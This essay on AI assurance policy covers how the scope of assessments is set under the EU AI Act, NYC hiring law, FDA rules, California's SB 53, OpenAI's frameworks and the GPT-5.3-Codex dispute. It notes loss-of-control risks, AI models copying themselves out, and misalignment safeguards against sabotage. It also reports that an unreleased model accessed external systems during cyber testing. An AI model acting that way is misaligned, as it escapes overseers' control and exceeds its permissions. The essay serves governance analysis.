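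If the bank instead uses the API to build a new credit-scoring system around Larkfield's model, the bank is the provider of that system from the start and Larkfield is a supplier. The act requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply. This duty has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses, and the exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Larkfield could still refuse to supply the bank.

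It can be unclear when a customer has changed a system's purpose. An employee who once asks a general assistant to compare two applicants has not obviously done so, but a company that routes every application through it probably has. CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the European arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology has asked the Commission to specify when deployers take on providers' responsibilities. Until it does, Larkfield and the bank could each believe the other is responsible for the assessment.

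### Employers who decide whether a hiring law applies to them

The EU's system has not yet produced any evidence about how honestly providers will classify themselves, but New York City's Local Law 144 has. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. It requires employers to have their hiring tools independently audited every year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the tool.

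The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or lets its output overrule conclusions from other factors. If an employer gives a tool's score 51% of the weight and an interview 49%, the tool is covered. If each counts for 50% and the score cannot overrule the interview, the tool is not covered. Applicants would hardly notice the difference, and only the employer knows the weights.

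In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, covering fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants. But the researchers could not conclude that the 373 employers with no posted audit report had broken the law. Some may have used no automated tool, some may have used one in a way they judged to be outside the law's scope, and some may have been in breach. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

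Nearly all the audit reports that Wright and colleagues found showed impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but the researchers point out that employers' discretion could also explain the result. An employer with a bad audit has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law does not cover it, so the published audits are a poor sample of the hiring tools in use.

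A regulator with access to employers' records could separate the three groups, but New York City's regulator did little to separate them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Those cases were only potential because published material alone often could not settle whether the law applied. Still, the difference suggests that the department had not looked very hard. Complaints were also unlikely to reveal violations the department missed, since an applicant who has received no notice may not know that a tool was involved.

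Local Law 144 has no equivalent of the EU's register of claimed exemptions. If employers had to file a one-page statement that they use a tool but consider it out of scope, researchers could at least distinguish them from employers that use no tool. The statement might be false, but the employer would be on record making a claim that an inspector could check.

### Medical advice with a disclaimer

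In hiring, the employer knows how much weight it gives the tool's output, but with medical advice, the developer may sincerely say that its model is not for diagnosis while the model diagnoses people anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The agency can infer that intention from the product's design and the circumstances of its sale as well as from the maker's claims, so a disclaimer is evidence of what the maker intends but doesn't settle it.

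Congress has exempted from medical device regulation some software that advises clinicians, provided, among other things, that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Weissman and colleagues (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support*, tested whether GPT-4 and a Llama 3 model would stay within such limits when given criteria from the FDA's guidance and asked about a range of clinical situations, including emergencies. Both models readily gave the kind of specific advice the FDA would expect from a regulated device, although the agency had not authorised any large language model for this use.

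The study shows that instructing the models to stay within the rules did not reliably make them do so. It does not show that OpenAI or Meta had sold an illegal device, because a model can produce device-like output without being intended for medical use. A first-aid manual also tells readers exactly what to do in an emergency, but it cannot take account of a patient's age, symptoms and medicines, whereas a chatbot will if the user supplies them. Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better or give more detailed medical advice.

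In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA continued to decide case by case, according to what a product is intended to do. It relaxed its approach to clinicians' software in one respect. It said it did not plan to enforce device rules against software that would be exempt except that it offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Software that advises patients directly is not covered by the clinicians' exemption. General chatbots are therefore not exempt as a class, but the agency does not treat them as devices merely because they can answer medical questions.

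Developers' marketing makes it harder to separate covered uses from excluded ones. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health that same month, it said that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. These statements are compatible, because people can use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment or understand an insurance form. But an assessor who excluded medical advice because of the disclaimer would ignore a use that the developer had measured and built a product around.

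### Permitted uses with technical limits

If a developer's stated purpose is unreliable, a scope statement must define the covered uses in some other way. The strictest way is to list the permitted uses and make the system refuse all others. Larkfield could sell the bank a version that answers questions about accounts, has access only to the tools it needs for that, and declines other requests. An assessor could then test whether it performs the permitted tasks safely and declines the rest. The bank would not have to trust Larkfield's stated purpose, because the scope would describe what the system does.

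The drawback of these limits is that the customer no longer has a general-purpose system. This may suit a bank's customer-service agent but would ruin a product that people buy because it can help with almost anything. The limits can also fail when users describe a forbidden task as a permitted one. Withholding a tool is more dependable than asking the model to recognise a purpose, since an agent with no means of transferring money cannot transfer it, however the user words the request.

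### Forbidden uses

Most developers of general-purpose models instead permit everything except a list of forbidden uses. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies, for example, forbid using its services for tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Such a list preserves the model's generality and gives the developer grounds for closing an account. But it omits any harm the developer has not thought of, and unless someone enforces it, it is little evidence of how people actually use the model.

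Enforcing an exclusion is difficult when the excluded use is rare. Suppose Larkfield's app receives 10 million requests a month and 10,000 of them concern hiring. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of other requests would stop 9,500 hiring requests and 99,900 others. More than nine in ten blocked requests would be mistakes, and 500 hiring requests would still get through. Larkfield would be tempted to loosen the filter to reduce complaints, which would let more hiring requests through. An assessor should therefore ask for both error rates rather than accept the filter's existence as proof that the exclusion works.

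### Capability, whatever the use

An assessor can also ignore the stated purpose and test what a model can do. This approach underlies the EU's separate duties for models with systemic risk, which currently depend largely on a computing threshold. Testing capabilities suits dangers such as help with cyberattacks, where one successful misuse could do great harm and terms of service will not deter the attacker.

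The EU's 2026 amendments apply a similar idea to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the act has banned providers from marketing a system for this purpose. It also bans a system with a different purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider of an ordinary image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban just by prohibiting users from making such images. The EU lists refusal training, output filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, and requires providers to correct misuse that they observe or others report.

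This rule is much harder to avoid than the high-risk classification because it depends on what the system produces and how well the provider has guarded against forbidden output. It works partly because lawmakers could describe that output precisely, which is harder to do for an unfair hiring decision. A ranked list of applicants looks the same whether or not the ranking is fair, and its effect depends on who applied and how the employer used it. A capability test would only confirm that Larkfield's model can rank applicants, and finding bias would still require the employer's own data.

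Capability tests also reveal only the capabilities that testers manage to elicit. In the debate over the Commission's draft, abeldantas argues for applying the rules on capability and the rules on high-risk uses in parallel. This seems right for assurance too, since a job applicant learns very little from an assessment of a model's hacking ability.

### Observed use

The remaining approach is to look at how people actually use the system and bring common or consequential uses into scope. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) applied automated classifiers to a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, so no researcher had to read them. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7%. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so the same share would amount to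 roughly a billion messages a week. Many would have been about exercise or skin cream, but even a small fraction about serious symptoms would be too many for an assessor to dismiss as an unintended use.

People used Claude quite differently from ChatGPT. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, matched more than four million Claude conversations to a US government database of job tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half of use. A scope based on ChatGPT's traffic would fit Claude badly, so each developer needs evidence from its own users.

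Both studies covered consumer accounts and left out the API. Anthropic added API traffic to a study in September 2025, but a developer that sees a request to compare two people's work histories may not know whether it came from a recruitment tool or a history website. Anthropic's method also reports only on groups of conversations from enough different users, which protects individuals well but can hide a rare and dangerous use.

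Developers cannot observe how a model is used in time to set the scope of an assessment before its release, though evidence about an earlier model may help. Relying on observed use can also reward a developer for not monitoring it. Larkfield could keep no usage statistics and then truthfully report that it had observed no use of its model for hiring. A developer that bases a scope statement on observed use should therefore state which products it monitored, for how long and by what method.

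None of this monitoring is possible for an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to run. The developer can count downloads but cannot see what people ask the model. It can forbid uses in a licence but has no account to close, and users can leave out its filters or retrain the model to stop refusing. An assessor can still test the model's capabilities before release, and should also test a version whose refusals someone has tried to remove. The EU's new ban on sexual images partly accounts for this problem. It depends in part on whether a system can produce such images without significant technical modification, and it takes open-source release into account when determining which corrections are reasonable. If removing a safeguard takes one changed setting, the provider could hardly call it adequate. If it takes skilled retraining, the provider may have met its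 duty, but people can still run the retrained model on computers that neither the provider nor an assessor can see.

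## Deciding which risks are covered

An assessment can cover every model a developer runs and every use people make of it, yet give a bank no information about fraud. Suppose Larkfield puts all its products in scope but asks the assessor to test only whether its models would help someone build a biological weapon. The assessor finds no problem and the certificate is accurate, but the bank does not know whether its agent will help someone commit fraud.

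Larkfield could keep fraud out of the assessment in several ways. It could omit fraud from its list of risks. It could list fraud but define it as schemes that cost more than $1 billion, so that hardly any real fraud would count. Or it could define fraud sensibly, promise extra safeguards for any model that can run a scam unaided, and then judge that its own model cannot. A reader can spot an omission by comparing the list with the risks they worry about, and a narrow definition by reading it. But to check whether the model can run a scam unaided, the reader needs test results that perhaps only Larkfield has.

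### The lists in the EU and California

The EU Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
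- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

Signatories must also look for other risks. They start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They draw on examples such as mental health, discrimination, privacy and concentration of power, consider past incidents and near misses, and work out which of these risks their model could pose. Their tests must include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour.

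The word "systemic" excludes many of these risks. A risk qualifies only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Biased ranking of job applicants might fail the first condition, because much weaker models can do that too. The experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Their reading of the AI Act is reasonable, as the Act deals with hiring tools separately. But the inclusion of "non-discrimination" among the Code's examples does not mean that every signatory has tested for it.

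California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the harm must arise from a single incident of a listed kind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gives the kinds as expert-level help with CBRN weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits autonomously, and escape from the control of its developer or user. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts catastrophic risk with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

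Suppose criminals use Larkfield's model to write letters that cheat 100,000 pensioners out of $15,000 each. The total loss of $1.5 billion exceeds California's figure, but it probably still wouldn't meet the state's definition, because it comes from many separate frauds and the criminals, not the model, committed them. Laws against fraud still apply, and California's definition suits a law meant to prevent disasters. But it would be a poor basis for telling the bank that Larkfield has its risks under control.

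### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a much higher threshold for harm than California does. It covers "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI runs tests and prepares safeguards for three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

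A capability belongs in a tracked category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The path to harm must be plausible, the relevant capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The outcome must also have been impossible with the tools available in 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The fraud against pensioners would fail on severity and probably on novelty. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably fail the last criterion because it builds up slowly.

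These criteria help a company concentrate on the worst outcomes, but the one about measurement is awkward for assurance, because a risk can be large even if nobody can measure it. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of "research categories", such as nuclear and radiological threats, which could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria.

Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will address it by other means, including rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. A model could still pass every test in the framework without anyone measuring how persuasive it was.

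OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code, and it names all four of the Code's risks. It divides capabilities into three tiers for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. The CBRN tiers are mostly about biology and chemistry because OpenAI thinks nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. The framework sets no tiers for the fourth risk, harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

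OpenAI has a point, because the effect of a propaganda campaign depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches. But a developer could test whether conversations with its model change people's minds. The Code also requires measurable capability tiers for each of the four named risks and allows other criteria only for additional risks. The published document is a summary, so the full version for the AI Office may contain more. The summary shows that OpenAI has listed manipulation as a risk, but not that it has decided how much manipulative ability would be too much.

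| List | Named risks | How serious the harm must be | Search for other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Significant impact on the EU market, able to spread at scale | Required |
| SB 53 | Expert-level CBRN help, autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, escape from control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Not part of the definition |
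| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI reviews its categories periodically |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The same four as the EU Code | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | OpenAI describes "structured processes" |

### Harms that most lists leave out

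Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon with the EU Code and the California and New York laws. They found that only one of their four risk categories, information security, was fully included in the company policies, the state laws and the Code. This category includes theft of a model or of users' data.

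They rated two other categories as fully included in the Code but only partially included in the company policies and state laws. One is intentional misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks. The other is unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files.

Coverage was weakest for "emergent social phenomena," which include emotional dependence on AI, psychosis that AI induces or enables, and help with self-harm. The state laws omit these harms, and the company policies and the Code cover them only partially. A parent choosing a chat app for a child would probably ask about these harms first.

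This comparison is useful but coarse, because a single rating for all the companies hides any differences between them, and "fully included" describes what a document covers rather than what a company does. Brundage and colleagues also checked their four categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is some evidence that the list is broad enough for harms already reported, but past incidents cannot show that it will cover new ones. They deliberately left out some harms, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, so that auditors would focus on harms that can be directly linked to a company's actions.

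### Which thieves count

A developer can narrow even its information security commitments by choosing which attackers it means to stop. The Code requires signatories to name these attackers, who must include outside groups without state backing. It describes such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who start with no access and spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A developer could protect itself against these groups and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service, although the Code also calls for it to consider any other attackers it expects. The security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

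Signatories must also consider insiders. The Code defines insiders broadly to include senior managers, senior researchers and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its definition of the insiders its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop. ASL-3 is a set of protections that Anthropic requires once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. A company can have an honest reason for such a change. It should not promise protection it cannot provide, and it is much harder to stop staff who need access to model weights for their jobs from copying them than to stop a stranger.

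But the employees who are hardest to guard against may also pose most of the risk. Suppose 50 of Larkfield's 1,000 staff can access the weights, and its security standard excludes those 50. The standard covers 95% of the staff but leaves out everyone who could steal the weights without first breaking into something. It may also protect less against outsiders than it seems to, because a criminal who takes over one of those 50 accounts gets the same access. Anyone relying on such a standard needs to know how many people it excludes and what they can access.

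### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model deserved the rating, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

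Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity brings safeguards that include protection against theft of the model, misuse by customers, and, for large-scale use inside OpenAI, misalignment. Misalignment here means that the model works against the company's intentions, for example by sabotaging research.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. The group argued that this broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long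 series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The disputed text is a table. One column defines the capability that makes a model High and does not mention autonomy. The next describes the resulting dangers and contains the phrase "in conjunction with". The last requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and does not repeat the condition. The Midas Project's reading fits the layout better. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose, because a model that cannot act alone for long could not easily sabotage anything. OpenAI plausibly intended this reading, but a company can't expect outsiders to hold it to intentions it didn't write down. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the criteria that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

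A second table, on the research categories, leaves the question unresolved. Its entry for long-range autonomy requires a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. The requirement could apply to any such model, or only to one that also has long-range autonomy.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone still had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies and the judgement of its internal experts. Its system card contains evidence on both sides. The model failed every challenge in an outside test of multi-stage cyber operations. But OpenAI wrote that its own cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.

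OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but it did not assume long-range autonomy, although it could not test for it robustly. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading of the table.

OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months and thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But it conceded that this monitoring was not in real time and could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report on internal use.

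California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. By his account, a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, may change it, and must not violate it or lie about it. If so, OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the table before the release. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. That incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex posed the same danger.

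The way a developer scores its tests can also decide whether a model meets a trigger. Suppose Larkfield's trigger is 50 correct answers to 100 questions about cyberattacks, and its model gets 42 right and refuses to answer 12. If refusals count as failures, the score is 42 and the safeguards don't apply. If they count as successes, because the model may know the answer but be unwilling to give it, the score is 54 and the safeguards apply. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which is the more cautious choice. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, considers this choice defensible, but objects that the system card for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, does not distinguish it from a purely technical decision.

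### How reviewers score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed review of such frameworks, finds large gaps in how companies identify risks. The review, conducted for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It includes a quotation and the reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

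Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These totals also reflect matters such as governance. The median score for identifying risks, which is more relevant here, was 16%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every one of those criteria would have scored 47%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

Most of the 12 companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They tended to concentrate on familiar categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Some had also weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

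The low totals are weaker evidence against the companies than they appear. Stelling and colleagues took their benchmark from earlier work by a group that included one of their co-authors, and a different benchmark would have given different percentages. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether commitments existed but not how good they were, and that a written policy may not match what a company does. A company could be searching hard for new risks without having promised to. The near-zero scores are still a problem for assurance, because an assessor who checks a company against its own framework cannot fault it for not doing something the framework doesn't mention.

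### A fixed list or the developer's own

Developers can revise their own lists faster than regulators can. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in place that November, and all five versions were dated between April and September of that year. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. A risk that emerged soon after a review might stay off an official list for a long time. Martino Lena also thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology changes so quickly.

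Fixed lists can also encourage box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues draw this warning from financial auditing, where a focus on procedure can lead auditors to miss wider problems. If Larkfield pays an assessor to check four risks, the assessor has little reason to look for a fifth.

But a developer that can quickly add risks can also remove them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category, removed persuasion from the framework, and moved long-range autonomy, previously part of a tracked category, to the research list. Ten months later, OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by arguing that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no robust way to test. OpenAI may have had good reasons for each change, but none of the changes required an outsider's agreement.

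The argument from speed also depends on developers looking for new risks, but the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed contain few commitments to do so. It is therefore better to combine a short compulsory list with a duty to look for more risks, as the EU Code does, than to leave the whole list to the developer. The compulsory list stops a company from dropping an inconvenient risk and lets readers compare companies, while the duty to look further gives an assessor a reason to ask about risks outside the list.

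Under this arrangement, a company can still name a compulsory risk without deciding how much of it is too much, as OpenAI's public summary does with manipulation. The duty to look for other risks is also hard to enforce, because a developer can look, conclude that nothing else is systemic and stop. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make value judgements, so that they must show what they decided at each one. For risk lists, this could mean that developers publish the risks they considered and rejected, with their reasons. If Larkfield had to write that it left out fraud because no single scheme was likely to cost $1 billion, the bank would know that the assessment was not meant for it.

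A longer list of risks also costs more to assess, or leaves less money for each risk. The compulsory part should therefore be short and concentrate on harms that could reach people who never chose the product, such as a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, because those people cannot protect themselves by reading a scope statement. The additions can depend on the product and who uses it. They should include emotional dependence and self-harm for the app on the child's phone, and fraud and leaks of customer data for the API that the bank buys.

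## Choosing who sets the scope and by what rule

A compulsory list of risks stops the developer from choosing which risks are assessed, but it doesn't settle which models, products and uses an assessor examines. The lightest remedy is to let the developer keep choosing these but require it to publish the choice. Stricter rules put everything in scope by default or have someone other than the developer choose.

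### What publishing the scope achieves

Suppose Larkfield can commission a broad audit or a narrow one. The broad audit costs $1 million. Larkfield passes it 60% of the time, and a pass brings in $3 million from buyers, so Larkfield nets 0.6 × $3 million − $1 million = $800,000 on average. The narrow audit costs $300,000, and Larkfield passes it 95% of the time. Buyers who don't read the scope mistake the narrow audit for the broad one, so a pass still brings in $3 million if no buyers read the scope, but only $1 million if they all do. On average, Larkfield therefore nets 0.95 × $3 million − $300,000 = $2.55 million from the narrow audit if no buyers read the scope, and 0.95 × $1 million − $300,000 = $650,000 if they all do.

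If a share r of buyers read the scope, the narrow audit pays

0.95 × (30 − 20r) − 3 = 25.5 − 19r.

This falls below 8 only when r is more than 17.5 ÷ 19, or about 92%. Even if every buyer reads the scope, the broad audit comes out ahead by only 1.5.

The two costs are close to Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates for their two lowest levels of audit, but the pass rates and earnings are invented. The table changes one assumption at a time to show which ones matter.

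| Change | Broad audit pays | Share of buyers who must read the scope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 92% |
| Buyers who read the scope give no credit for a narrow audit | 8 | 61% |
| The broad audit costs only 3 | 15 | 55% |
| After failing either audit, Larkfield can fix the problem and pass a retest for 5 | 18 | 44% |
| Larkfield passes the broad audit 95% of the time | 18.5 | 37% |

The result depends most on how hard the broad audit is to pass and how strongly a certificate influences buyers who don't read it. A developer with safe products has more reason to choose the broad audit, but it still needs many buyers to notice the difference. Buyers' shares are measured by spending, so one large bank that reads the scope can matter more than thousands of customers who don't. The example excludes lawsuits and damage to Larkfield's reputation, which would make the narrow audit less attractive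 if Larkfield expected customers to discover what it had left out.

Publication is cheap and helps careful buyers, so there is little reason not to require it, but it will often be too weak on its own. Banning the narrow audit would work better on Larkfield, which would still gain 8 from the broad one. The ban could backfire with a smaller developer that earns only 12 from a pass. That developer would lose 2.8 on average from the broad audit, so it would probably go without any audit, and its customers would know even less.

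### Everything is in scope unless the firm can isolate it

Companies that handle payment cards follow a stricter rule, set by firms that lose money when card data leaks. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the big card companies founded, writes the security standard for card data. Card companies and the banks that process shops' payments decide who has to show that they comply.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) covers every system, person and process that stores, processes or transmits card data. It also covers any system with unrestricted connections to those systems, and anything else that could affect the data's security. A firm may leave a system out of scope only if the system is so isolated that an attacker who took it over still could not affect card data. If the firm has not divided its network, the whole network is in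 scope.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) recommends assuming that everything is in scope until someone has verified otherwise. This is advice rather than a requirement, but a firm that applies the standard's own test for exclusion will reach much the same result. The assumption resembles the test for misleading exclusions, in which the reader supposes that whatever was excluded is in as bad a state as is plausible.

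The firm still sets the scope first. At least once a year, it has to trace where card data is stored and sent, confirm that the scope covers all of it, and record how it decided. The assessor then has to check the scope and, if the firm isolated systems to narrow it, verify that the isolation is adequate. According to Pellera's *PCI DSS v4.0 Requirement 12.5.2*, a vendor's summary, the yearly review includes justifying the environments left out. Service providers have had to repeat the review every six months since 31 March 2025, according to an unofficial copy of the standard on WithPCI.

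The Cloud Security Alliance explains that firms always had to validate their scope, but assessors did not have to record whether they had done so, and many firms neglected it. Version 4.0 of the standard therefore made scope validation a separate requirement that a firm can fail. Any AI assurance scheme that copies the default-in rule should include such a requirement, since assessors who don't have to record a finding on scope may never ask about it.

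The rule's main advantage is that a firm has to re-engineer its systems to narrow its scope. A shop that separates its tills from its office computers gets a cheaper assessment and gives thieves fewer routes to the card data. Larkfield, by contrast, can narrow an ordinary audit by deleting the word "API". The standard also lets some firms use a cheaper self-assessment questionnaire. This is a better concession to small developers than a narrower scope, because the questions still cover everything that matters, even if nobody checks the answers as closely.

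But isolation can fail. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that attackers commonly break into systems firms considered out of scope and move from there towards card data. The Council does not estimate how often this happens, so its warning is better evidence that firms misjudge the boundary than that the rule reduces theft.

Larkfield could apply the rule, almost unchanged, to its model weights. It can trace every copy of them, and the research cluster that sends them to the API would be in scope unless Larkfield could show that a break-in there could not expose them. The rule is much harder to apply to a model's behaviour. Card data passes through particular machines, but a model can help a fraudster wherever someone runs it, and a firewall cannot separate that ability from the ability to write letters.

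### The US government's test for cloud services

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services that its agencies use, has a similar rule with a looser test. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include everything "likely" to handle federal customers' data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider must also document how information flows through the service. If it relies on another company's service that meets the test, it must explain why it does so and how it limits the risk to federal data.

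Providers could adopt the rule from 4 July 2026, when it began to apply to new applicants on FedRAMP's newer "20x" route. It will apply to new applicants on the older route from 1 January 2027. Services that already hold a certification have until their first assessment after that date.

FedRAMP's word "likely" leaves the provider more discretion than the payment card standard's "could". An earlier version, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Standard*, defined "likely" as a reasonable degree of probability based on context. Suppose Larkfield's customer-support software cannot read government data, but someone who took it over could use it to trick an engineer into granting access. The software is in scope under the payment card test unless Larkfield isolates it, whereas under FedRAMP's test Larkfield could argue that such an attack is possible but not likely.

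FedRAMP chose the looser test partly to spare assessors from reviewing components that make no difference to security. In *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard*, the draft behind the rule, FedRAMP expected most metadata (data about data, such as the time of a message) to fall outside the scope. The current rule includes metadata whenever it meets the general test. This approach is sensible for a large cloud service with thousands of components. But a language model's failures are harder to predict, so the provider's first guess about what is likely deserves less trust.

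Two other features of FedRAMP would have helped Larkfield's bank. Providers must clearly mark and keep separate any material they add about products outside the assessed service. The agency also decides whether its own use of a service falls under the programme. FedRAMP keeps no list of services that are always exempt, because the same cloud service can be inside the programme for one use and outside it for another. With a general-purpose model, too, the buyer usually knows more about the intended use than the developer does.

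### Buyers who write the requirements themselves

Buyers can also write the scope. Under the Common Criteria, a government agency or a group of users can draw up a protection profile for a type of product that states the threats the product must resist, the conditions that may be assumed and the requirements it must meet. A maker that claims to conform cannot leave out a threat its product handles badly. Competing products are also easier to compare because evaluators have assessed them against the same profile.

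A profile written by outsiders protects buyers only if they face roughly the conditions it was written for. People who connected Windows 2000 to the internet faced different ones. Such a profile also does not ensure that a laboratory tests well. The profile for the British card terminals required resistance to tapping, but researchers still tapped one with a paperclip.

A group of banks could write a profile for AI agents that read account data and send messages. The profile might require tests for fraud, data leaks and instructions hidden in customers' e-mails, with the agent's real tools connected. Larkfield could decline to be assessed, but it could not exclude e-mails from the assessment and still claim to meet the profile. The banks would have to update the profile as agents gained new tools, which could be expensive. Parents choosing a chat app are much less likely than banks to organise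 and write a profile, so a consumer group or public agency would probably have to write it for them.

### Software that reads the audit letter

Few people check whether an assurance certificate lists everything it should, but a computer can do so easily. Browser makers automate this check for certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. An authority typically holds several certificates of its own and can use any of them to vouch for a site. If auditors miss one and the authority guards it badly, a criminal might use it to impersonate a bank.

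Mozilla and other browser makers therefore keep a shared database of these certificates. Software checks the auditors' letters for the fingerprint of each certificate in the database, a long identifying number calculated from the certificate. If a fingerprint is missing from the letters, the software flags it, and the authority has to correct the omission or risk losing the browser's trust. The detailed policies differ between browsers and change over time.

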